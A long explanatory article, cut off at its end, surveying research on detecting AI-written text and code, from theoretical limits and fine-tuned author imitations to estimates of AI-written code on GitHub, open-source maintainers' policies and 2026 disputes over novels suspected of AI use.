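Humanizers can also damage the text. One passage in the Chicago audit was Claude Sonnet 4's account of a bill that failed in the North Dakota Senate. StealthGPT's version adds a witness and blames the bill's failure on "a recent court loss".

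Asking a model to imitate a particular author worked better against Pangram than StealthGPT did. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, although all three detectors had caught almost everything the same models wrote from a plain request. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with miss rates between 24% and 29%. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but one of the 99 fiction imitations by the three models. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6%.

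### Is there a limit to detection?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection must become harder as models write more like people, however good the detector. They proved that no detector can exceed

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how differently two sources write. For each possible text, it compares the probability that the human source produces it with the probability that the machine source does. TV is half the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. TV equals one minus the overlap between the sources, and that overlap determines the minimum error rate of Schnell's ideal judge.

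Suppose there are only three possible thank-you notes. A person writes them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a machine with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The differences are 50, 0 and 50 points, so TV is 0.5 and the formula limits AUROC to 0.875. The best possible detector, which gives the third note the highest score and the first the lowest, has an AUROC of 0.825.

The formula holds because the machine's chance of producing a flagged text can exceed the person's chance by at most TV, whichever texts the detector flags. The true positive rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV, and can't be more than 1. The area under a plot of this maximum against the false positive rate gives the formula.

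If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.875. By the same reasoning, a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate would catch at most 50.5% of machine texts. When TV is 0, the AUROC limit is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The main reply came from Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They argued that as long as the two sources differ at all, a detector with enough samples from the same source can tell them apart. If one source supplied n independent texts, the total variation distance for the whole batch is at least

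1 − 2e^(−n × TV²/2).

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.5 for a single text, it is at least 0.98 for a batch of 40 independent texts. If it is 0.1 for a single text, reaching the same bound takes 1,000 texts. Combining texts therefore helps a website checking an account with hundreds of reviews much more than it helps a teacher with one essay. A longer essay supplies more evidence, but its sentences depend on one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples.

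The limit does not explain the failures of current detectors. The gap between a detector's true and false positive rates can't exceed TV, so a large gap shows that TV is at least that large. Pangram 4.1 caught about 97% of the machine texts in Desai and colleagues' datasets and flagged no human ones, so TV for those texts was probably at least 0.96. One of Nakajima and Mizuno's own classifiers, trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, caught 97.4% of them at a false positive rate of about 1%. Those abstracts were therefore easy to tell from human ones, and Pangram missed four fifths of them because it had not learned to recognize the new model's style.

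These calculations apply to models writing in their usual style. TV may be smaller when a model imitates a particular author, especially after fine-tuning on that author's books.

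## Models trained on a single author's books

Fine-tuning a chatbot's model on one author's books can replace its usual style with something close to the author's. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and LLMs to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang, and had readers compare the results. They report that expert readers mostly rejected the ordinary models' prose but favored that of the fine-tuned models, which also got past two leading detectors.

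### The contest

The 28 writers came from leading American creative writing programs. Nearly all held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the field's highest practical degree. For each author, three of them each wrote a passage of up to 450 words for $75, with no deadline. They received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of a published passage, and had to write a new version of that passage.

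In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Each human passage was paired with a machine passage about the same scene, giving 150 pairs.

In the fine-tuning condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the books of 30 living authors and cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words, which GPT-4o summarized. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the extracts, leaving the passage that the contestants had to write out of the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one passage, which was paired with each of the three human imitations of that author, giving 90 pairs.

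The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain. Nobody told them who or what had written a passage. They made 10,920 comparisons, 6,600 in the prompting condition and 4,320 in the fine-tuning condition. In half of the comparisons, they chose the better-written passage, and in the other half, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style.

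The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine's passage, with the paper's odds ratios in brackets. A ratio above 1 means readers preferred the machine's passages.

| Machine passages | Readers | Machine's passage better written | Machine's passage closer in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 27% (0.13) | 29% (0.16) |
| Prompted | General readers | 57% (1.82) | 51% (1.06) |
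| Fine-tuned | Experts | 58% (1.87) | 74% (8.16) |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 70% (5.42) | 80% (16.65) |

Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models that were only prompted, and GPTZero flagged 91%. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged 3% and GPTZero flagged none. Neither flagged any of the 150 human passages. Pangram's 3% was one of only 30 fine-tuned passages, so its true detection rate on such text could have been as high as 17%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also used a strict threshold, counting a passage as flagged only if it scored at least 0.9.

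### How strong the preferences were

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. The paper divides the odds that a reader chose the machine's passage by the odds that the reader chose the human one. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so this squares the ordinary odds. Experts chose the fine-tuned passage as the closer imitation 74% of the time, which is odds of 2.86 to 1, or about 8.2 when squared. The paper calls this an eight-fold preference, but the experts preferred the fine-tuned passage by about three to one.

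*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports more lopsided figures from the same experiment, with a smaller group of 131 general readers. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the model was prompted, and the machine's in 62.2% when it was fine-tuned. These figures count each pair once, by majority vote among three experts, which moves them further from 50%.

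The experts clearly liked the fine-tuned passages much more than the prompted ones, but it is less certain that they thought the fine-tuned passages better written than the human ones. They tended to agree about which passage in a fine-tuned pair was better (a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Matching verdicts on one pair are weaker evidence than the same number of verdicts on different pairs. The paper's margins of error account for one reader judging many pairs, but not for several readers judging the same pair. After correcting for this, the experts' 270 verdicts on quality are equivalent to about 115 independent ones. If experts had no preference, a lead of at least 58% to 42% in either direction would occur about one time in ten. The 74% for style is far too high to be explained by chance.

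General readers had already slightly preferred the prompted machine prose for quality. They tended to praise writing that flowed or was easy to follow, and one complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice and the characters' motives. The Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' experiment also found the machine's passage easier to read in most pairs, so chatbot prose may have a general advantage with people who read for ease.

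With all readers combined, the machine won most comparisons on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. The exception on style was Tony Tulathimutte, where the imitation of him won only 18% of comparisons. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that some unusual voices resist imitation, but each model wrote only one passage, so the one imitating Tulathimutte may have been a poor sample. How much text an author had published made no detectable difference to readers' preferences.

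### Did removing clichés cause the reversal?

The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning removes the tells that experts dislike. Its evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between a passage's detector score and the experts' dislike of it runs through a measurable feature of the writing, such as clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers kept only those they both accepted.

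In the prompting condition, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector scores and experts' preferences, and three measured features together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, both shares were close to zero.

These results fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it. Even before fine-tuning, the features that the researchers measured accounted for only a quarter of the link between a passage's Pangram score and experts' preferences. The link itself is also not very informative, because Pangram scored nearly all the human passages close to 0 and nearly all the prompted machine passages close to 1, so the score did little more than separate the two groups. As it rose from 0 to 1, the odds that an expert would choose a passage for its style fell by a factor of 6.3, almost exactly the gap between human and machine passages (6.4). After fine-tuning, nearly every passage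 scored close to 0, which left too little variation to show whether experts still disliked high-scoring prose.

General readers' votes are also hard to explain this way. These readers did not penalize passages with high detector scores, so removing tells should not have made them like the machine's writing more. Yet after fine-tuning, the machine's share of their votes on quality rose from 57% to 70%.

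The experts' comments suggest that fine-tuning did more than remove clichés. In one scene, a Tulathimutte character named Kant comes out as gay by email. All three experts preferred the human version to one by prompted GPT-4o, in which the following weeks stretched out "like an overcooked spaghetti noodle". But all three preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human passage, and praised its strong narrative voice, humor and internet slang.

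The results support the claim that the whole procedure caused the reversal, but they cannot establish which part of it, or which change in the prose, was responsible. Besides their extra training, the fine-tuned models worked from a short instruction instead of the long prompt with 20 extracts, and ordinary GPT-4o tidied their output. Researchers could test directly whether clichés caused the reversal by deleting them from the prompted passages, or inserting some into the fine-tuned ones, and asking new experts to judge the edited passages.

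### Objections to the comparison

The passages were at most 450 words long. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend this length, arguing that a short passage isolates the voice and quality a writer must sustain in a longer work, and that people can already assemble books from such pieces. But the contestants also received a summary of a scene the original author had invented. The plot habits that gave away machine stories in *StoryScope*, such as tidy endings and missing subplots, had little chance to appear.

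Judges didn't compare the quality of the machine's passages with that of the famous authors' own. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that judges might have recognized the originals or found them online. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, which introduces a podcast about the research, is therefore wrong to say that students preferred AI imitations "to the writers themselves". The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate Junot Díaz better than a writing student can, but not that the model writes as well as Díaz.

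Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that the MFA students who wrote the human imitations may not be especially good at imitation, and that recruitment was limited because some writers refused to work with AI researchers. But they argue that young writers often learn by imitating others, and that the participants could choose whom to imitate. Several participants have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers. Still, the instructions gave the writers 20 extracts, while fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompts. Someone who had spent years parodying one author would be harder to beat.

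The researchers replaced any fine-tuned model's passage that left out part of the scene or copied a phrase from the original. They then had ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies, but they describe no such step for the human passages. Even after GPT-4o's edits, detectors flagged very few of the fine-tuned passages.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The same number of words would cost $25,000 at the writers' rates. As the paper acknowledges, the AI figures leave out the work of planning, selecting and editing more than 200 short passages to form a book. Nobody in the study tried to do this.

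Some people already publish machine-written fiction. Unfinished follow-up research classed 2,625 of 14,000 self-published fiction books as AI-generated, more than 600 of them entirely, according to KIAC's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, an Indian Institute of Science report on a talk about the study. If that count relied on detectors, it would miss most books by fine-tuned models.

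In a lawsuit over Meta's use of books, the American judge Vince Chhabria suggested that AI-generated books would take few sales from well-known authors, because readers look for those authors by name. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that readers preferred imitations of such distinctive voices. That is a reason to worry about unlabeled imitations, but a blind test can't settle whether well-known authors would lose sales, because people buying a book can see whose name is on it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the effect of telling readers a text was AI-generated, and suggest that a low price might attract readers anyway.

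### Social media posts

Chakrabarty's judges chose the passages they preferred without being asked which ones a machine had written. Several were shaken in later interviews with Chakrabarty and Dhillon. One, who had felt "pretty good" at identifying AI-generated student essays, found the fine-tuned passages "surprising and frightening".

In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko of Canada's National Research Council asked people to identify AI-written posts. They were interested in fake grassroots campaigns, in which one organization posts as if it were many ordinary citizens. They collected 11,000 tweets that people had written before March 2022 about divisive subjects such as Brexit and abortion, and had LLMs write posts with the same topics and opinions. They used both ordinary chat models and models they had fine-tuned on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets. Fine-tuning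 cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours.

They then recruited 250 people online to label posts as human or AI-generated. Accuracy was 61.2% with ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% with the fine-tuned version. Ordinary GPT-4o had written longer posts than people do, with many more emojis and contractions, and fine-tuning removed almost all of those differences. Ordinary GPT-4o also used more hashtags than people did, but the fine-tuned model used fewer than people did.

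The detectors' accuracy fell more than the readers' because it started higher. GPTZero's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Dawkins and colleagues also trained classifiers on each model's own posts, an advantage that nobody trying to detect a secret campaign would have. Such a classifier was right 99.9% of the time on posts from ordinary GPT-4o and 71.6% of the time on posts from the fine-tuned version.

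They conclude that detection is not feasible when the fine-tuned model is private, even for someone with access to a closely related one. Their results are a little more encouraging. A classifier trained on posts from a second copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a subset of the same tweets, was 69.4% accurate on the first copy's posts, only slightly worse than a classifier trained on the first copy's posts. But a real defender would not know which tweets the campaign had used, and 69% accuracy is far too low for judging a single post.

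An accuracy of 69.4% might be enough for judging an account. On equal numbers of human and machine posts, it means that the true positive rate is about 39 points above the false positive rate, so the total variation distance for one post is at least 0.39. By Chakraborty and colleagues' formula in the previous section, about 60 independent posts from one source would raise it to 0.98. A campaign has to post a lot to look like a crowd, which gives the defender more evidence. A publisher with a single suspicious chapter can't accumulate evidence in this way.

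### Is the style a property of LLMs?

Producing text one token at a time does not make the recognizable chatbot style unavoidable. Fine-tuning removed most of GPT-4o's stylistic habits for a few dozen dollars, and the model still produced text that way. Neither study tested a base model, so neither establishes that post-training created those habits. Reinhart and colleagues provide stronger evidence that it did, because their classifier recognized post-trained models' output much more often than base models' output.

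That classifier still beat guessing on base models, and the one trained on fine-tuned GPT-4o's posts also beat guessing, so machine text seems to remain somewhat detectable even without the chatbot style. In the social media study, more capable models were harder to detect. Classifiers trained on each fine-tuned model's own posts were right 83.8% of the time for the smallest Llama model, 80.3% for a larger one, 74.1% for GPT-4o mini and 71.6% for GPT-4o. The remaining differences look more like imperfect imitation than a signature that all LLMs share. If so, they should shrink further with models newer than these, which all date from 2024.

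Longer texts may preserve more of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a classifier on the passages from their fine-tuned models, so those passages may contain tells that Pangram had not learned to recognize, as Muse-Glimmer's rewritten abstracts did.

Most people who use a chatbot to write an essay or report never fine-tune a model, so detectors' good results on ordinary chatbot prose still apply to them. People who do fine-tune are more likely to have a reason to hide their use of AI, as a paid propagandist or someone selling imitations of a popular novelist would. When a detector labels their text human, that is very weak evidence that a person wrote it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest watermarks for this reason, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

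## Counting AI-written code on GitHub

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of the new Python functions that American programmers published at the end of 2024 on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Python is a popular programming language, and a function is a named block of code that does one job, such as converting a date. The classifier behind the estimate would be unreliable for judging any single function, but estimating the share of AI-written code across many functions requires a much less accurate classifier than accusing one person of using AI.

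### How the study worked

To train the classifier, the researchers needed functions that people had certainly written, so they took functions from 2018, before LLMs could write usable code. Because programming habits change, they added some from test collections of 2022 and 2024. The total was 4,000, according to the 2025 preprint.

They then made AI counterparts in two steps. One LLM described in English what a function did, along with its inputs and outputs. A second LLM wrote a matching function from the description alone. Earlier researchers had used one model for both steps, which risked carrying too much of the original into the copy. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. Pangram's developers pair their training texts similarly.

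The classifier is built on GraphCodeBERT, a language model trained on code. It turns each function into a list of numbers that reflects the function's words, its comments and how values pass between its variables. A final layer converts the numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. Daniotti and colleagues trained the whole model on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest, where it had an AUROC of 0.96. By the calculation used earlier for pairs of texts, that is about 89% accuracy on single functions. The score may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used the test examples to choose the best version of the model.

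Finally, they collected more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes to a project) from 2019 to 2024. About 100,000 of the developers who made them were in the United States, and the other 60,000 were randomly sampled from China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The classifier scored 5 million functions from these commits. According to the preprint, the researchers kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, so most of the code they counted was new.

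### Why a weak classifier can still count

If the researchers know how often a classifier errs, they can subtract its errors from the total:

estimated AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones, and flags 332,000 of a million functions, or 33.2%. It would have flagged 10% even if people had written them all, so only the other 23.2 points are evidence of AI. Each function written by AI instead of a person raises the expected number of flags by 0.8, so the estimated AI share is 23.2 divided by 0.8, or 29%. However, 71,000 of the 332,000 flags are false, and nobody can tell which ones.

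A classifier that caught only 60% of AI functions and wrongly flagged 40% of human ones would still give the right estimate. It would flag 45.8% of the million functions, and (45.8 − 40) ÷ 20 is again 29%. But it would need more data to be as precise. With a sample of 10,000 functions, its margin of error would be about five points, compared with about one point for the better classifier.

The method works badly for individual developers. The preprint estimates each developer's AI use from eight functions at a time, and with so few, even the better classifier in the example would typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Daniotti and colleagues used these estimates to study productivity and found that going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter, with the increase concentrated among experienced developers. They think noise in the individual estimates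 makes the 3.6% figure too low.

More data does not correct an estimate based on wrong error rates. If the classifier in the example actually flagged 15% of human functions, the true AI share would be 24%. If it actually detected only 70% of AI functions, the share would be 39%.

There is some evidence that the false positive rate was about right, at least at first. The preprint's corrected estimate for 2020 is about 0%, as it should be, and the estimates jump after the releases of GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant), ChatGPT and GPT-4. But programmers may have changed their habits by 2024, for example by using automatic formatters more or by copying the style of chatbots, and the classifier might mistake some of that code for AI's. The true positive rate is also uncertain, because the AI functions in the training data came from tidy descriptions, whereas a coding assistant often uses the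 surrounding file and a programmer may then edit its suggestion. Daniotti and colleagues report somewhat lower accuracy on code from real conversations with chatbots, so their estimate could be too low. Since these errors push in opposite directions, 29% could be several points too high or too low.

Comparisons between groups also depend on the detector's error rates. The estimated share of AI-written code was 23% to 24% in Germany and France, 20% in India, and lower in Russia and China. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for an estimated 37% of their code, and the most experienced developers for 27%. If the code beginners write themselves looks more like a chatbot's, the true gap is smaller.

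Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, show what can happen without such a correction. They ran existing detectors on code from eight well-known projects from 2021 to 2025. They had no code of known authorship from those projects, so they kept one detector's default threshold. The share of code that it flagged fell over the period. The detector probably responded to something other than LLM use, or missed code from newer models, since otherwise the fall would mean that programmers used LLMs less after ChatGPT appeared. The flagged code was often in tests, which tend to be repetitive, and repetitive code is predictable whoever writes it. Ji and colleagues stress that their results are only a proxy for AI use.

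### Tells in code

Code leaves less room for style than prose, because a program with the wrong punctuation won't run, but programmers still choose names, layout and comments. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) pairs functions from GitHub with ChatGPT's versions of them. One function rotates a point around the origin, and the lines that do the rotation are nearly identical in both versions. The human programmer called the function "rotate", called one of the results "newx" and wrote out the formula for converting degrees to radians. ChatGPT called the function "rotate_coordinate", called the result "rotated_x", used Python's built-in conversion and declared the type of every input.

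Layout also seems to help distinguish AI-written code from human code. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on 500,000 samples, mostly in Python, and tested them on 100,000 more. The best one used only countable features such as line length, naming style and the number of loops. It scored 0.971 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of AI code that the classifier catches. Its most useful features were the average indentation in spaces and in tabs, the proportion of blank lines, and how deeply the code is nested. They suggest that people indent without thinking while models do it systematically. But their ranking shows only how useful each feature is, not whether many blank lines point to a person or a machine.

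*Whitespaces Don't Lie* may also overstate how much detection depends on whitespace. *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) reports that running every sample through the same automatic formatter lowered accuracy only slightly, at least for GPT-3.5. A classifier may use whitespace when it is available and other clues when it isn't.

Comments were more useful in Task 13 of the 2026 SemEval workshop, a competition where teams trained on one set of code and had to classify code in unfamiliar languages and from unfamiliar kinds of project. In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) started with about 30 features and kept two: the proportion of lines that are comments, and the proportion of words in the comments that are verbs. Chatbots tend to explain what each step does, even when it is already obvious from the code.

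They also found text left over from chatbot replies. Chatbots put code in a formatted block labeled with the name of the language, and in about 5,000 of the 500,000 training samples that label, such as "python", was left on its own line. Other samples contained ordinary sentences among the code. Flagging any sample in which more than 30% of lines looked like ordinary language caught 10% of the AI samples and only 0.1% of the human ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of AI authorship by about 100. However, this method may work much better on a benchmark than on GitHub, because a stray label or sentence would usually stop a program from running, and programmers would probably delete it before publishing.

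### Do code detectors expire?

Classifiers score very well on code that resembles their training data. In *SIEVE*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) trained one on code from nine recent models in four programming languages, and it reached an F1 score of 0.948. Such scores can fall quickly, as the SemEval results show. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) tried to prevent this, for example by hiding variable names during training so that their model could not rely on them. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100.

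| Classifier | Familiar code | Unfamiliar languages and projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and Nur | 99.3 | 84.5 |
| Yotkova and colleagues, using GraphCodeBERT | 98.2 | 25.1 |
| Yotkova and colleagues, using CodeT5+ | 97.5 | 49.4 |
| Yotkova and colleagues, using comments and a check for code that breaks off | 64.8 | 63.9 |

A program that always gave the same answer and was right a third of the time would also score 25. Yotkova and colleagues attribute the fall to the training data, which was 91% Python. Indentation is part of Python's grammar, so a model trained mostly on Python can learn indentation patterns that mean little in JavaScript or C++. Their comment features were much less accurate on familiar code but lost almost no accuracy on unfamiliar code. Nirob and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that models like GraphCodeBERT handle change better than countable features do, but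 they tested only on data much like their training set.

Daniotti's classifier also uses GraphCodeBERT. Its task is easier because it was trained on Python functions from GitHub and classifies other Python functions from GitHub. The main risk is that it may be less accurate on code written by new models.

*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) argues that detectors become obsolete as models change. Djire compared three existing detectors with eight general-purpose LLMs. Two of the detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, labeled almost every program AI-generated, so their accuracy was 50% because half the programs were human-written. Asking GPT-5-mini directly worked much better, with an accuracy of 76% to 96% depending on which model had written the code. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 71% of the time on ChatGPT's programs but only 33% of the time on Amazon CodeWhisperer's.

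The dataset is very small, with 18 programming problems, 18 human solutions and 126 AI solutions. It also cannot show that age is the cause. The AI solutions come from a dataset published in early 2024, and some are by ChatGPT, the model GPTSniffer was built to detect. According to Rahman and colleagues, GPTSniffer had reached 96% on programs from a textbook, so it seems to have failed here because the programs were different. *AICD Bench* (2026), a much larger benchmark, also found detectors "far below practical usability" on unfamiliar languages and projects.

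Daniotti and colleagues provide better evidence about newer models, because they tested their classifier on LLMs released after they had collected their data. The study's published data cover Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and o3. The classifier still recognized these models' code, though somewhat less accurately, and it improved after retraining. All four models have since been superseded, so the test covers only the start of the classifier's decline in accuracy.

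If a detector becomes less accurate, researchers can miscount AI-written code without noticing. Suppose AI's share of new functions doubled from 29% to 58%, while the true positive rate of the classifier in the earlier example fell from 90% to 60%. The classifier would flag 39% of functions, and a researcher still using the old error rates would estimate AI's share at 36%. Researchers can avoid this by remeasuring the true positive rate on new functions written by current models. Updating the false positive rate is harder, because few functions from 2026 are certain to be human-written. No correction is possible for a detector that flags everything, as GPTSniffer nearly did, because its true and false positive rates are both 100% and the calculation would require dividing by zero.

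### Code that a person and a machine both wrote

Most of these experiments assume that each piece of code has one author. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, made a more realistic test for Capital One, an American bank. They took Python files from a 2019 collection, had an LLM replace some passages with descriptions of what they did, and then had an LLM write new code from the descriptions. This produced more than 4,000 files that mix human and AI lines. The researchers then ran each project's own tests, where they could find any, to see whether the mixed files still worked.

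The better of two detectors had an F1 score of 0.56 on single lines and 0.48 on runs of consecutive lines by the same author. If AI had written 40% of the lines, a program that called every line AI-written would score 0.57. The detector relies on how predictable the code is, and a single line contains very little evidence of that. In a separate part of the competition, for mixed and deliberately disguised code, the system described in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) was competitive but well behind the best.

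The 29% estimate has the same weakness. If a programmer accepts a function from an assistant and rewrites half of it, the classifier still has to label the whole function as either AI-written or human-written. The figure is best read as the share of functions that look more like AI's work than a person's. It doesn't directly measure how much code people typed themselves.

### Recognizing AI code by eye

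Xu and colleagues asked developers to tell functions written by people from functions written by ChatGPT, and report that the developers found this very hard without a tool. They relied on coding style, the logic of the code and intuition. Each sample was a single short function, which may offer as little evidence as the dating profiles did.

In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (2024), three markers at Durham University graded 100 submissions for a physics coding course without knowing who had written them. Students had written 50, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the other 50, some of them with a student's help. The markers also guessed whether a student or AI had written each one, and were right 85.3% of the time. The students' work averaged 91.9%, against 81.1% for the best AI submissions, so the markers may partly have been recognizing weaker work. That clue would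 disappear once a model did the assignment as well as the students.

*Beyond Generating Code* (2023), a smaller study of a data visualization course, found that GPT had written eight of the 12 assignments that teaching fellows labeled "maybe human". The fellows were right that GPT's work tended to be generic, but wrong that it never wrote informally.

All these experiments used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether programmers or teachers can recognize code written by models from 2025 or 2026, and the experiment with frequent chatbot users has no equivalent for code.

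Teachers have found other kinds of evidence. One instructor quoted in *Editrail* (2026) typically learns that students have used AI when they come to office hours, and another has teaching assistants ask students about their solutions. Racovan and May (2026), in *Argus*, describe software at Purdue University that tracks a student's progress through an assignment as well as the style of the code. It found signs of LLM use by 45% of students in a large programming course in spring 2026. Flagged students tended to get lower marks in supervised written exams. Students who rely on AI may learn less, but weaker students may also be more likely to use it. Neither explanation helps establish whether a particular student used AI, and Racovan and May warn about the harm of false accusations.

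### Does taste apply to software?

People who use an app never see its code, so they can't tire of its style the way readers can tire of a chatbot's prose. Only the programmers who read and maintain the code could come to prefer code written by humans.

Programmers care about style, but they often want the qualities that make AI-written code recognizable. Xu and colleagues found that ChatGPT followed coding standards more strictly than people did, with more informative names and declared types. Many teams make everybody use the same automatic formatter so that nobody's code looks individual. Programmers might welcome this uniformity, though a novelist would hate it in her prose. Excessive comments are an exception, because they give readers more to read and can become wrong when somebody changes the code.

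Programmers could also dislike machine code for its quality rather than as a matter of taste. The Durham markers gave AI submissions lower marks without knowing who had written them, but those results are more than two years old. Researchers could show programmers working code by people and by current models, without revealing which is which, and ask which they would rather maintain. None of the studies described here did this.

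### How maintainers have responded

The strongest reaction against AI code has come from the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often unpaid volunteers. Outsiders usually propose changes through pull requests, which a maintainer reads before deciding whether to merge them into the project.

Some projects have banned AI contributions. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, did so in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, followed in 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and its maintainers doubted that anyone could certify this for a model's output. Other projects, such as the terminal program Ghostty since August 2025, instead require contributors to say whether they used AI.

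At the end of January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed the bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. They had been receiving large numbers of worthless reports, many of them AI-generated. A few months earlier, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had praised a researcher who used AI tools to find real bugs, so the objection was to wasted time rather than to AI itself. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers early on for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues describe that ban as a precaution against unreliable content.

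QEMU objects to the origin of the code, while curl objects to its quality and the burden of checking it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that reviewers in general are closer to curl's position. In its survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, but their technical reasons for stopping a review were largely the same for both. Before approving AI-written code, they wanted evidence of independent reasoning more than tests or explanations, and they valued a clear statement of who was responsible for the code. They were answering a questionnaire about labeled code, so they may behave differently when they review code.

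Reviewers often have to guess whether AI was involved. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists the clues they use, most of which lie outside the code. They include the description of the change, its tests, the commit history and how the contributor responds to questions.

Much AI code may get no scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human pull requests within the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. People were more likely to comment directly on human pull requests, and their comments on AI-generated ones were often instructions to the agent.

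A ban on AI code is hard to enforce because current detectors are unreliable on unfamiliar projects and on code that mixes human and AI writing, and contributors can choose not to disclose that they used AI. Maintainers can more easily ask contributors to explain their changes, as the teaching assistants in *Editrail* do with students. Contributors who understand their code would pass even if an LLM wrote it, while someone who copied a colleague's code without reading it might fail.

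## Novels withdrawn in 2026 over suspected AI use

In 2026, publishers, agents and a prize jury had to decide four disputes over whether novelists had used AI. All four authors deny that they wrote their books with AI. Researchers who test readers and detectors can count the mistakes because they know who wrote every text, but in a dispute like these the novelist may be the only person who knows, and even the novelist may not know if an editor reworked the text.

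### *Shy Girl*

In February 2025 Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a young woman whose captor makes her live as his pet. Early reviews were good, and thousands of people rated the book on Goodreads. According to The Washington Times (2026), many readers then began to voice suspicions about it. Hachette Book Group, one of the largest American publishers, had meanwhile acquired the novel and planned to release it in the United States in May 2026. In March the New York Times gave Hachette evidence suggesting that the book was AI-generated, and Hachette cancelled the release a day later.

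A spokeswoman quoted in Futurism's *Plot Twist* said that Hachette's American and British imprints had carried out a "lengthy investigation in recent weeks", so the decision may not have been sudden. Detector output was probably part of the evidence. A blog post by Writeo (2026), a software vendor, reports that Pangram scored the manuscript 78% machine-generated, but this figure is second-hand.

Ballard said she did not use AI herself but that an editor she hired for the self-published version did. Publishers Weekly (2026) describes the editor as a friend. Ballard said she could not give details because she was taking legal action, and that the affair had ruined her name over something she "didn't even personally do".

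A detector cannot test this account, because a chatbot leaves much the same traces in the wording whether the author or the editor used it. If Ballard is right, the detector could have flagged the text correctly even though the public is wrong about her. The best evidence would be the manuscript from before the editor received it, which anyone could compare with the published version. Thad McIlroy, who writes about the book trade, complained that Hachette had cancelled Ballard without giving her a chance to defend herself in public.

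### *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

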